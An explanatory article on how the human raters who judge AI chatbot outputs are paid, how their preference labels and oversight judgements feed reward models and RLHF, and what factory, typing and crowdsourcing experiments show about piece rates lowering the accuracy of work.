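# Paying human raters for volume or for accuracy in AI feedback

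## How are the people who rate AI outputs paid, and what is their work used for?

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. A rater (also called an "annotator" or "labeller") reads a chatbot's answers and picks the better of two, scores a single answer, or checks whether it is true and safe to show. The companies use these judgements to train and monitor their models. Most raters work for contractors or through online platforms. Their pay may depend on the number of items they finish, the hours they work, the quality of their judgements, or some mixture of these.

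Economists have long studied whether to pay workers for quantity or quality. In AI feedback, the choice affects more than the rater's own output, because a model learns from the ratings and people who never see the ratings then use the model.

### From one label to a trained model

For example, a rater might see a user's question about whether two common painkillers can be taken together safely, with two answers from the same chatbot below it. The rater checks both answers against written guidelines, perhaps looks up the maximum dose, and clicks on answer A. The software stores the question, both answers and the rater's choice in a record called a preference label.

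The developer gathers many thousands of these and trains a reward model on them: a second model that takes in a question and an answer and gives out one number, a score. The usual link between scores and clicks is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. If they are equal, a rater has an even chance of picking A. If A's score is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' clicks as probable as possible. The click on A therefore raises the scores of A and answers like it, and lowers the scores of B and answers like it. If the rater picked A because it was longer and looked thorough, the reward model shifts slightly towards rewarding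 length.

The remaining steps don't involve the rater. The chatbot generates many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the chatbot to the preference labels directly. This changes the mathematics, but the result still depends on the labels. In the basic version of either method, a label counts the same whether the rater skimmed for twenty seconds or checked for twenty minutes.

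A preference label only compares answers, and both answers about the painkillers may be wrong. Oversight data are judgements on whether a piece of AI work is correct, safe or acceptable in itself, such as a rater marking the painkiller answer "unsafe, exceeds the daily dose". Developers can train on these judgements too, but they also use them to test a model before release or to monitor it afterwards, where a careless "looks fine" lets a fault through. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records platforms' policies, lists the work Anthropic buys from data platforms as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke the model into misbehaving). Preference selection yields preference labels, and the other two yield oversight data.

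Google has relied on this distinction in public. *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* (Tangermann) relays the company's reply to a Guardian report on the contractors who rate its Gemini chatbot. Google said that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The word "directly" leaves room for indirect effects. Raters for the company also rewrite responses, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), and rewriting is ordinarily a way to make training examples. Even if the ratings only measure performance, careless ones would mislead whoever decides that a model is good enough, which is hardly a smaller problem.

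### What each pay scheme rewards

The table lists the main arrangements. In it, *t* is the number of minutes a rater spends on an item, *p* is a fixed fee, *w* is an hourly wage, *b* is a bonus and *T* is a time limit in minutes.

| Scheme | Pay for one item | What one more minute on the item earns |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | *p* | Nothing, and it delays the next fee |
| Plain hourly pay | *w* × *t*/60 | *w*/60 |
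| Hourly pay with a cap on paid time | *w* × *t*/60 up to *T* minutes, then no more | *w*/60 until the cap, then nothing |
| Hourly pay with a throughput target | *w* × *t*/60 | *w*/60 now, and a greater risk of losing the job |
| Hourly pay with a per-task bonus | *w* × *t*/60 + *b* | *w*/60, but it delays the next bonus |
| Accuracy bonus on top of any of these | The above, plus *b* if the work meets a quality standard | The above, plus *b* times the gain in the chance of meeting the standard |

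A piece rate rewards speed. Mindrift, a platform for freelance AI trainers, gives an example on its site of two people working on a project advertised at $30 an hour. One finishes ten tasks in an hour and the other finishes three. Both earn the same fee per task, so the first earns more than three times as much. The advertised hourly rate is based only on the effort the platform expects a task to take.

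Mindrift pays only for tasks that pass a quality check, and it warns its contributors that speed without quality will not pay. The check sets a floor, though, and nothing in the fee rewards work above the floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three minutes on a task gives an 80% chance of approval and six minutes gives 96%. The quick worker submits 20 tasks an hour and collects for 16. The careful one submits ten and collects for nine or ten. Extra time raises hourly income only while a 1% increase in time buys more than a 1% increase in the chance of approval, and once most tasks pass anyway, doubling the time cannot double the passes. Someone living on the fee has every reason to satisfice, that is, to do just enough for the answer to be accepted. (The wider hazard, that effort drifts to whatever part of a job the employer pays for, goes by the name of the multitask problem.)

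Plain hourly pay has the opposite effect. Raters earn money for each extra minute, whether they spend it checking a dosage table or doing nothing, so the scheme rewards slowness. Slow work isn't necessarily careful, but hourly pay at least lets raters be careful without losing income.

Some employers who pay by the hour stop paying after a set number of minutes on an item, or require a certain number of items an hour and drop raters who fall short. Once a rater passes the time cap, or if the hourly target is strict enough, the pay works much like a piece rate, even if the contract specifies an hourly wage.

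An accuracy bonus is the only entry in the table that rewards raters for being right. To award it, the employer needs a way to measure accuracy, such as mixing gold questions, which have known answers, into the ordinary work.

### What companies put in writing

Mercor, which recruits experts to train and grade models for AI laboratories, advises its customers in *Incentive Structures* to pay by the hour, at least at first. It argues that annotators paid per task rush the instructions, take shortcuts and do the minimum that avoids trouble. They also skip hard items for easy ones, which leaves too few hard cases in the finished dataset, and checking individual answers would not reveal the shortage. Because instructions change constantly, a fair price per task also goes out of date within weeks. Mercor acknowledges the objection that annotators paid by the hour have no reason to be efficient,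 and it suggests hiring well, keeping people interested and watching for outliers.

It also considers hybrid pay schemes. Adding a bonus per task to an hourly wage discourages dawdling but encourages rushing. A cap on paid time discourages people from taking on complex items that would exceed it. Paying for quality requires an objective way to rate it, which Mercor thinks will probably lead to disputes and more overhead.

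Mercor gives no measurements to support its advice, and it has a financial stake in it. The company charges a fixed percentage on top of what the annotator earns, so it makes more when customers pay generous hourly rates. It partly concedes this when it lists over-qualified hires as a drawback of hourly pay. Mercor mainly argues that saving 10% on each example is trivial compared with the cost of having to retrain a model on better data. That is plausible for a frontier lab, but other firms still pay per task.

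One of them is TELUS Digital, which supplies raters to search engines. Its *Content Reviewer* job listing, which closed in October 2026, gave "estimated hourly earnings" of $14, with pay depending on the tasks completed and the work available. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, says that it pays by the hour or by the task depending on the project, from $10 to $50 an hour, with extra rewards on some projects for specific outcomes. Given these terms and Mindrift's explanation, a rater often can't tell from an advertised hourly figure whether the job pays for time.

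That caveat applies to all the figures on advertised pay, which vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a running tally of job boards, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Among law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. For the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and specialists in condensed matter physics $170.

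At the low end of the pay range, a Venezuelan labeller in Medellín who works for five platforms told the news agency AFP that she earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task (*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, Dawn, 2025). To make $5 an hour, she would have to finish a task every three minutes at 25 cents each, or every 36 seconds at 5 cents each. Scale AI told AFP that its pay bands are clear and that its hourly rates match or exceed the local minimum wage.

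AI laboratories publish very little about how they pay raters, so an outsider who wants to know how the labels behind a given model were paid for has to ask the raters. In its system card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation", but the quoted passage gives no rate, pay scheme or time limit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 points of disclosure. One point covers how the people who produce a model's human-made data are paid, where they are and what protections they have. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier under a different set of questions, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

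### What raters report

The largest recent attempt to document how data workers in the United States are paid is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

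Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped or escalated a task because of time limits, and a third did so every week. The union found its respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with a grievance are probably over-represented, and the percentages describe the 160 respondents, not the whole trade. The skipping is still notable because Mercor warns its customers about the same avoidance of hard items under per-task pay, and many of these respondents earn an hourly wage.

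In interviews for the same survey, workers described how time limits reduced their pay. A rater at Telus had five minutes to check each video, though some were hours long. As this worker understood the system, spending ten minutes on a video still earned only five minutes' pay. At $14 an hour, a figure other Telus raters gave, that is $1.17 per video, so a rater who took ten minutes would effectively earn $7 an hour. A former Outlier worker described a harsher rule, under which a task that ran over its maximum time expired and paid nothing. On one project, testers had two hours to make a chatbot misbehave and were paid nothing if they failed. Yet two hours of failed attempts provide useful information about a model's safety, and a tester who is about to lose the money has a motive to report a doubtful result as a success.

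These are individual accounts, but other firms' published terms make them easier to believe. Mindrift states that it does not pay for tasks that expire before submission. In a milder case, a worker interviewed in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* earned $15 an hour, but a lower rate for time beyond what the company expected. The company also paid nothing for 12 hours of training alongside 36 hours of paid work, which lowers the average from $15 to about $11 an hour.

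The best-known time limits are those for people who rate Google's models. Google buys much of this work from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, which uses smaller staffing firms. A fact-checker at one of these firms, Digitive, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she has five minutes per task and that the firm closely monitors how long she takes. A colleague recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of the Google rating projects told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the contract was not yet secure. According to Tangermann's account of the Guardian's reporting, another rater described pressure to work faster while she dealt with answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. In 2023, contractors on Bard, Gemini's predecessor, already had as little as three minutes for some answers, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors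 say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

Pay for the Google work varies by employer. According to Goreja, workers told WIRED that GlobalLogic's own "super raters", many of them with advanced degrees, earned $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontractors' workers earned $18 to $22 for the same job. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors are the employers and are responsible for working conditions, and that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct. Google does not address the time limits in the quoted parts of this reply or the one to the Guardian.

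### Why accuracy is harder to pay for

Counting finished items costs nothing because the platform logs each one on submission, and the total is indisputable. To pay for accuracy, an employer needs to know the right answer, and much of this work has no agreed one. An employer can look up the maximum dose of a painkiller, but whether a reply was "helpful" under a set of guidelines is often arguable, and which of two condolence letters is kinder may have no answer beyond what most people prefer.

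Employers grade raters even on subjective work. A former Outlier worker complained to AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company treated subjective projects as objective. This worker specialised in business, but someone without a business background had marked down the worker's answers on the subject. Managers discouraged an appeal because appeals take labour, and recommended submitting more good work to raise the average. The quality score therefore gave the worker another reason to produce volume.

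Having a second rater check every item also roughly doubles the cost, and how that rater is paid can affect the checking too.

Raters are paid before the effects of their mistakes are known. Mindrift, for example, pays twice a month. A wrong preference label is one of thousands used to train a reward model, so if the chatbot gives bad advice half a year later, nobody can trace it to that label. Mistakes in oversight data are a little easier to detect, but only when a rater wrongly passes an answer as safe, because that answer may later cause an incident. If a rater wrongly rejects a good answer, it disappears and the mistake goes unnoticed. Raters themselves seldom learn how things turned out. According to Tangermann, one rater who worked on Gemini through GlobalLogic said the team had no idea where its work was going or how anyone used it.

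Some employers set accuracy targets. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a 97% accuracy requirement, measured against guidance documents that did not cover the range of answers raters saw each day. Only 14% of the survey's respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear.

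## Why would pay by volume lower accuracy, and does it in ordinary workplaces?

The theory of the multitask problem began with Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Economists had until then mostly treated incentive pay as a way to make people work harder, with the drawback that it exposed them to bad luck. Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that when a job has several parts, incentive pay also affects how workers divide their attention among them. Their example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics said that teachers would concentrate on what the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

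### How a reward for speed takes effort from care

A cut-down version of the model, which Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) set out in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, has two kinds of effort. A worker puts effort *e*<sub>1</sub> into quantity and *e*<sub>2</sub> into quality. For a rater, *e*<sub>1</sub> would be the effort of getting through comparisons and *e*<sub>2</sub> the effort of checking the answers before choosing. The employer can count the quantity but can't see the quality, so pay consists of a fixed sum *g* and a piece rate *a* on quantity. The worker chooses the two efforts to maximise

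$$g + a\,e_1 - C(e_1, e_2)$$

where *C* is what the effort costs the worker, expressed in money.

The result rests on two assumptions about *C*. The first is that people do some work of both kinds even without a bonus, because idleness is dull and most of them care a little about the job. *C* is therefore lowest at some positive amount of each effort, and it rises ever more steeply away from that point. The second is that the harder someone pushes for speed, the more tiring it is to be careful as well (*C*<sub>12</sub> > 0, where subscripts stand for derivatives).

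At the worker's best choice, a small change in either effort gains nothing, so

$$C_1 = a, \qquad C_2 = 0$$

On a flat wage *a* is zero, and the worker stays at the point where effort costs least. Now let the employer raise *a* by a small amount *da*. Both conditions must still hold afterwards, which means

$$C_{11}\,de_1 + C_{12}\,de_2 = da, \qquad C_{12}\,de_1 + C_{22}\,de_2 = 0$$

The second equation gives *de*<sub>2</sub> = −(*C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub>) *de*<sub>1</sub>. Putting that into the first gives

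$$\frac{de_1}{da} = \frac{C_{22}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2} > 0, \qquad \frac{de_2}{da} = \frac{-C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2} < 0$$

The denominator is positive because each additional unit of effort is harder on the worker than the last. A higher piece rate therefore leads workers to put more effort into quantity and less into quality, even though the employer has done nothing to discourage care.

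Some invented numbers make this easier to picture. Let

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_2-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1-1)(e_2-1)$$

so that a worker on a flat wage puts in one unit of each effort. With a piece rate, the two conditions become

$$(e_1-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_2-1) = a, \qquad (e_2-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1-1) = 0$$

The second condition implies that each extra unit of speed reduces care by half a unit. At *a* = 0.3, speed (*e*<sub>1</sub>) rises from 1 to 1.4 and care (*e*<sub>2</sub>) falls from 1 to 0.8. The worker is working harder overall, and an employer who looks only at the count will be pleased. But if a unit of care is worth more than twice as much as a unit of speed, the employer is worse off even before paying the bonus.

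Quality falls only because working faster makes careful work harder. If *C*<sub>12</sub> were zero, *e*<sub>2</sub> would stay at 1 whatever the piece rate. If working faster made careful work easier, a higher piece rate would raise quality.

An employer who could measure care could also pay for it. In the example, adding a payment of 0.15 for each unit of *e*<sub>2</sub> brings care back to 1 and leaves speed at 1.3. But real measures of quality reflect luck as well as effort. In Holmström and Milgrom's full model, workers who dislike risk want to be compensated when measurement errors make their pay vary. If a quality bonus *b* depends on a measure whose error has variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, the cost of that risk is ½*rb*<sup>2</sup>*σ*<sup>2</sup>, where *r* is how strongly the worker dislikes risk. This assumes the error is unrelated to errors in counting output. As the measure of quality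 gets noisier, the bonus worth paying on it shrinks, and so does the piece rate an employer can safely set beside it. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be best even when output is easy to count and workers would respond strongly to being paid for it. Holmström later said in a talk reported by MIT Sloan that low incentives or none might be best where a task is hard to measure.

The 1991 paper also contains a reason for platforms to pay by the piece. An employer can stop people in an office from spending paid hours on something else but has little control over people at home, so Holmström and Milgrom expect home working to go with stronger performance pay. They also advise putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. For AI feedback, that might mean a piece rate for tagging images and an hourly wage for judging medical advice. In his Nobel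 lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from models of pay alone to models in which firms also rely heavily on nonfinancial instruments, such as job design.

### Secret inspectors in five factories

To test the model, a researcher has to measure quality that the employer doesn't see, without the workers finding out. Hong and colleagues secretly hired inspectors to do this in an experiment between 2009 and 2012 on 126 workers at five clock and electronics firms in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The workers packed wall clocks and GPS attachments, fitted circuits into alarms, or put together small parts of clock mechanisms. The factories counted each worker's output, but they sampled at most 5% of the goods for quality and kept no record of who had made the faulty ones.

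Each session took about three days. After a baseline day, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter thanking them for their hard work. The next day the groups swapped. In one session the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each clock part beyond 700 an hour. The targets averaged 24% above normal output, and in a typical session the bonus added about 40% to a day's pay. The inspectors counted every worker's faults hour by hour, away from the shop floor or after everyone had gone home.

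Compared with the thank-you letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Quality probably fell, but 72.4% is a poor measure of how much. Both figures are differences in logarithms, which match ordinary percentages only when they are small, and a literal conversion would turn 72.4% into more than a doubling. But about a quarter of the hourly records had no faults, and since zero has no logarithm, Hong and colleagues added a tiny number to every record. This makes a move from no faults to one fault count as an enormous change. On plain averages, workers made 1.2% of all possible faults under the thank-you letter and 1.6% under the bonus, a rise of about a third. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

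The factories differed in how they normally paid, and this turned out to matter a good deal.

| Bonus compared with thank-you letter | Workers normally on flat hourly pay (64) | Workers normally on piece rates (62) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hourly output, from logarithms | +29.0% | +3.7% |
| Change in defect rate, from logarithms | +97.0% | Not statistically significant |
| Average defect rate, thank-you letter | 2.37% | 0.123% |
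| Average defect rate, bonus | 3.16% | 0.125% |

The bonus in the right-hand column came on top of an existing piece rate, so the results there don't show that piece rates are harmless. According to the model, those workers had already moved effort from quality to quantity before the inspectors arrived. They also barely sped up, so there was little extra speed that could have lowered quality. Their low defect rates aren't conclusive either, because they did different tasks from the workers on flat pay. The left-hand column better shows what happens when an employer starts to pay for volume.

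The example above would not produce this split, because each increase of 0.3 in the piece rate reduces care by the same 0.2. Hong and colleagues derive the split by adding assumptions, mainly that extra effort becomes harder at an increasing rate, so people already working near their limit respond less to a bonus. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure anyone's limit.

The percentages above come from the 2015 draft. In the abstract of the version published in the *International Economic Review*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) give no percentages but report the same pattern, in which workers traded quality for quantity and the effect was statistically significant only for those on flat pay. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) had made a stronger claim about the other workers in an early version, writing that the bonus raised their output slightly "without affecting quality".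 The lack of a significant effect does not show that quality was unaffected.

The thank-you letter itself raised output by 9.4% over the baseline day, and by 21.1% among workers on flat pay, with no significant increase in defects. These workers could evidently speed up without becoming careless, but quality suffered when the factories paid them to go even faster.

The bonus also increased the number of sound items, because the gain in output was much bigger than the loss to faults. A clock maker might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it is worse where one fault does more harm than several good items do good, or where nobody will find the fault later. The workers knew that the bonus would last only a day, so a reputation for sloppy work had little time to hurt them. Someone who hopes to stay on a project for months might take fewer risks.

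### Fining people for mistakes

In 1995 the economist Edward Lazear argued that the right pay formula could solve the problem. A typist paid by the page makes too many mistakes, and one fined heavily for mistakes types too slowly, so some combination of a page rate and a moderate fine must suit the employer. Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013) tried a version of this on 59 university students in Shenzhen in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*.

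The students believed they were doing an ordinary internship, typing survey questionnaires into a computer. Another firm had already entered and checked the same questionnaires, so a program could find almost every mistake, which in effect made every item a gold question. Each day, a supervisor checked a random 50% of the morning shift and 10% of the afternoon shift.

For the first seven working days after training, everyone earned 50 yuan a day, and those who did badly in a check received a reprimand. Then everyone moved to a piece rate of 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, with a fine for those whose work the supervisor checked:

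$$\text{pay if checked} = 1.2 \times N \times (1 - 1.5E)$$

Here *N* is the number of questionnaires and *E* is the share of entries with errors. A student who completed 50 questionnaires with 4% errors earned 56.4 yuan if checked and 60 yuan if not.

| | Errors on daily wage | Errors on piece rate | Words a day on daily wage | Words a day on piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of students checked | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |
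| 50% of students checked | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |

The piece rate brought more words and more errors when checking was light, but slightly more words and fewer errors when checking was heavy. The difference between the two error rates grew by 0.32 percentage points, about 9% of the original rate. On the daily wage, the same difference in checking had not affected errors. Heywood and colleagues conclude that checks improve quality when pay depends on them.

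The amounts were small. By cutting errors from 4% to 3%, the student with 50 questionnaires would have saved an average of 0.45 yuan a day under heavy checking and 0.09 yuan under light checking. One extra questionnaire earned 1.20 yuan. It is a little surprising that such fines changed anything, and the students may have reacted more to the thought of a fine than to its size.

The design cannot separate the effect of heavy checking from that of an early start. The students drew lots for their shift, which makes the two groups comparable as people, but the shift also set the level of checking, and the heavily checked group started at 8.30 in the morning. The groups also differed before the piece rate began, when the heavily checked students typed 2,900 fewer words a day. Heywood and colleagues suspect that supervision without money demotivates people, but the early start could explain the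 gap just as well.

The other problem is that everyone changed pay on the same day. No group stayed on the daily wage, so we can't tell how two more weeks of practice and boredom alone would have affected errors. Comparing the changes in the two groups removes any influence that affected both equally, so the 0.32-point gap is more reliable than the rise or the fall alone. It could still be misleading if, say, the afternoon students got bored faster. There was also no group on a piece rate without fines, so the experiment can't show how much errors would have risen if mistakes hadn't been fined.

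The students' attitudes mattered about as much as their pay. For each additional point they gave the job on a five-point scale of meaningfulness, students typed nearly 700 more words a day and had an error rate 0.18 percentage points lower. This is a correlation, and people may find a job more meaningful because they are good at it. Students who had expected to earn more typed faster but made more errors when checking was light and fewer when it was heavy.

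### Workplaces where quality held up

Several field studies have found that paying for volume raised output without changing quality. The best known, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), examined the American windscreen company Safelite. Its installers had been fitting about 2.5 windscreens in an eight-hour day, though each took only an hour or two. When the company switched from hourly pay to a piece rate, output per worker rose by 44%, partly because more capable installers joined, and profits increased.

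Hong and colleagues note that Safelite's installers had to redo faulty work at their own cost. This amounted to a large fine for installers who could have been earning the next fee. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, a review of this research, adds that the quality of installations fell after the piece rate came in, and that Safelite dealt with the problem by making installers repair bad work before taking new jobs. If that order of events is right, Safelite is an example of a piece rate lowering quality and of a repair rule correcting it.

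Tree-thinning crews worked under a similar rule in an experiment by Lan Shi, which Heywood and colleagues summarise. Workers on a piece rate had to redo any sampled trees that failed the standard. They thinned more trees than workers on an hourly wage and did so equally well. In a study in Malawi, also summarised by Heywood and colleagues, quality checks improved the work but somewhat reduced the quantity. These results agree with the model, since the workers had a financial reason to take care.

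In other cases, quality did not fall even though nobody paid for it, because the employer could see it. Tanjim Hossain and John List, two of the researchers behind the Fujian experiment, had earlier tested output bonuses in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no trade-off between quantity and quality. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor on reviewers for the *Journal of Public Economics*. The journal paid some of them for submitting reports on time, and they became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't, became slightly shorter.

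The referee experiment is helpful because the same people wrote both pieces for the same payment, and only the anonymous piece got shorter. Most of the other evidence that visibility matters compares different trades, which differ in many ways besides who can see the faults. Length is a crude measure of quality, and a shorter report may be no worse. Still, together with the evidence from Safelite and the Shenzhen students, the experiment supports the fairly simple explanation that pay for volume lowers quality when quality is neither paid for nor seen.

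Paying for volume doesn't always lower quality. Nobody traced parts back to the Fujian workers on piece rates, yet a bigger reward for volume produced no measurable loss of quality. Omar Al-Ubaydli and colleagues even found better work under a piece rate than under a flat wage. Their explanation, according to *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems* (Organizations and Markets, 2012), is that workers take a piece rate as a sign that the employer is good at monitoring, and so become careful about everything. If so, that belief could help an employer with new or temporary staff, but it would presumably fade among workers who submit careless work for weeks without hearing about it.

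Gratitude can also affect quality. In two experiments that Hong and colleagues cite, workers who were paid generously did better work in return, although their income didn't depend on quality. One experiment used a high flat wage for data entry, and the other used a high piece rate. Quality is most at risk when it is unpaid and unseen, but workers who like their employer or fear inspection may maintain it anyway.

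The software records which rater made each label, so raters' work is easier to trace than that of the clock packers in Fujian, but the record doesn't show whether the label is right.

Most of these experiments also use manual or clerical tasks in which faults are easy to spot, since researchers can hardly study a loss of quality they can't measure. There is less evidence on skilled judgement. The IZA World of Labor review describes doctors in Quebec who moved from fees for each service to a mix of a daily payment and smaller fees. They provided fewer services and spent longer on each. The review treats the extra time as better care, which it probably was, but longer appointments don't prove that patients did better. Its other example is an international law firm that had paid its partners purely by billable hours. When the firm cut that commission and added a bonus for other work, such as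 training junior lawyers, the partners shifted hours to that work.

If an employer can't see the quality of work, it can try monitoring workers more closely. *Money or Monitoring* (Cai, Luo and Wang, 2025) tested this in a Chinese car factory by randomly assigning some newly hired workers, who earned mainly an hourly wage, to one additional visit a week from an independent monitoring team. Managers rated these workers' work more highly, and the workers earned more in performance bonuses. The monitors also gave specific feedback, which may partly explain the improvement. Workers who were given a one-off payment of 1,600 yuan worked longer hours but got no better ratings. However, the workers who received extra visits were also more likely to quit, and replacing them cost more than the better work was worth.

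## What have crowdsourcing experiments found when the pay is changed?

Work on crowdsourcing websites is much closer to AI feedback than packing clocks or fitting windscreens. People do short tasks on a screen, alone at home, and often judge pictures or text. Many of the pay experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where "requesters" post tasks at a stated price and workers choose which to accept. The requester then approves or rejects each submission, and can add a bonus to approved work. Workers are not paid for rejected work, and each rejection lowers their approval rating, the share of their past work that requesters have approved. Many requesters admit only workers with a high rating.

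More money led to better work in some experiments and made no difference in others. Much of this variation comes from differences in the size of the bonuses and in how much extra effort could improve the answers.

### Higher fees and quotas

In 2009 Mason and Watts offered workers a fixed fee for each task and let them do as many as they liked. Workers did more tasks when the fee was higher but did them no better, according to Yin, Chen and Sun's *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013). Rogstadius and colleagues later found much the same. Yin and colleagues are not surprised, because a piece rate encourages people to do work that is just good enough, and a higher fee raises the pay for careless answers as well as careful ones.

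Mason and Watts had a different explanation. After the tasks, they asked workers what a fair fee would have been. Those who had earned more named higher figures, and whatever the fee, workers tended to say it should have been higher. They apparently judged what the task was worth by the fee on offer, which psychologists call anchoring, so the better-paid workers didn't feel better paid.

Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate with a quota, under which workers earned money only after completing a whole bundle of tasks. The quota produced better work for less pay. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) report in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* that workers on the piece rate put in less effort and completed fewer tasks. Since a quota also counts finished work, this suggests that different ways of paying by volume can have different effects. One plausible reason is that a quota discourages workers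 from skipping hard items, which Mercor warns about under per-task pay.

### Bonuses of 3 cents and 32 cents

An accuracy bonus should work better than a higher fee, because careless workers don't earn it. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared fourteen financial, social and mixed schemes on Mechanical Turk. Quality varied little between them. The few schemes that raised accuracy tied workers' pay to their peers' answers, which creates a risk of copying.

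Four of the fourteen schemes based pay on performance, but only 3 cents was at stake on a fee of 30 cents, as Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. Many people would not read something twice for 3 cents. A very small bonus may even make performance worse. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered 50 IQ test questions. Students did better with a decent bonus for each correct answer than with no bonus, but worse with a very small one. Some psychologists think a small payment replaces interest or pride in the work, though others dispute this.

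Yin and colleagues offered workers 1 cent per task plus an accuracy bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. In one kind of task, workers clicked on whichever of two buttons was green and earned the bonus if they made more than 400 correct clicks in three minutes. In the other, they had to find all five differences between two pictures. Every worker did two tasks of the same kind. When the bonus stayed the same for both, workers offered 32 cents did no better than those offered 4 cents, and those comparing pictures spent no longer on them.

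Everyone in the experiment was offered an accuracy bonus, so the result doesn't show that such bonuses are useless. Perhaps 4 cents was enough to get people to do their best, or perhaps none of the amounts had any effect.

Other workers in the same experiment responded to money, but only when the amount changed. Compared with workers whose bonus stayed at 4 cents, those whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents between the first and second pair of pictures improved by 0.30 differences more, and those whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents did worse by 0.62. A platform that starts a project on generous rates and then cuts them might therefore get worse work than one that pays the low rate all along. The experiment may overstate the effect of changing pay, because Yin and colleagues kept only workers who noticed what happened to their bonus, dropping about a fifth who couldn't correctly say afterwards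 whether it had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### Paying proofreaders for accuracy

Ho and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers that included a group with no bonus, so they could test whether a bonus improves work. They paid each worker 50 cents to list the spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words, with corrections. The researchers had planted 20 common mistakes in each article.

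Workers who accepted the task were randomly offered no bonus, a $1 bonus regardless of performance, or a $1 bonus only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Half of each group were also promised that correctly finding one mistake would guarantee their 50-cent fee. The first mistake always came before the third line, so these workers could be almost certain of receiving the fee.

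Among workers without that promise, those offered the accuracy bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered no bonus. Workers who got the extra dollar regardless of accuracy also found 1.3 more. But only about half the workers offered the accuracy bonus earned it, so their pay averaged 97 cents, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the dollar. Each additional mistake found therefore cost about 36 cents with the accuracy bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

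Both gains are only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042 and 0.036, on one-sided tests corrected for multiple comparisons). But Ho and colleagues tested the accuracy bonus again with new workers, who found 1.2 more mistakes than a new group without a bonus.

In the repeat, they also varied the standard for earning the dollar. Requiring 25% of the mistakes that others had found worked about as well as requiring 75%, with a gain of 1.1. Requiring 100% brought no clear gain, perhaps because some workers thought it hopeless and gave up.

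Some workers had to find 25% of the mistakes in an article to earn a bonus, while others had to find five. The article had 20 mistakes, so the two targets were practically the same, but the workers didn't know the total. Those with the target of five found 1.9 fewer mistakes than those with the 25% target. By subtraction, that is about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus, although Ho and colleagues report no test of that difference. The workers with a target of five read just as far into the article, so they may have read less closely. A bonus can evidently fail if workers know exactly how little they need to do to earn it.

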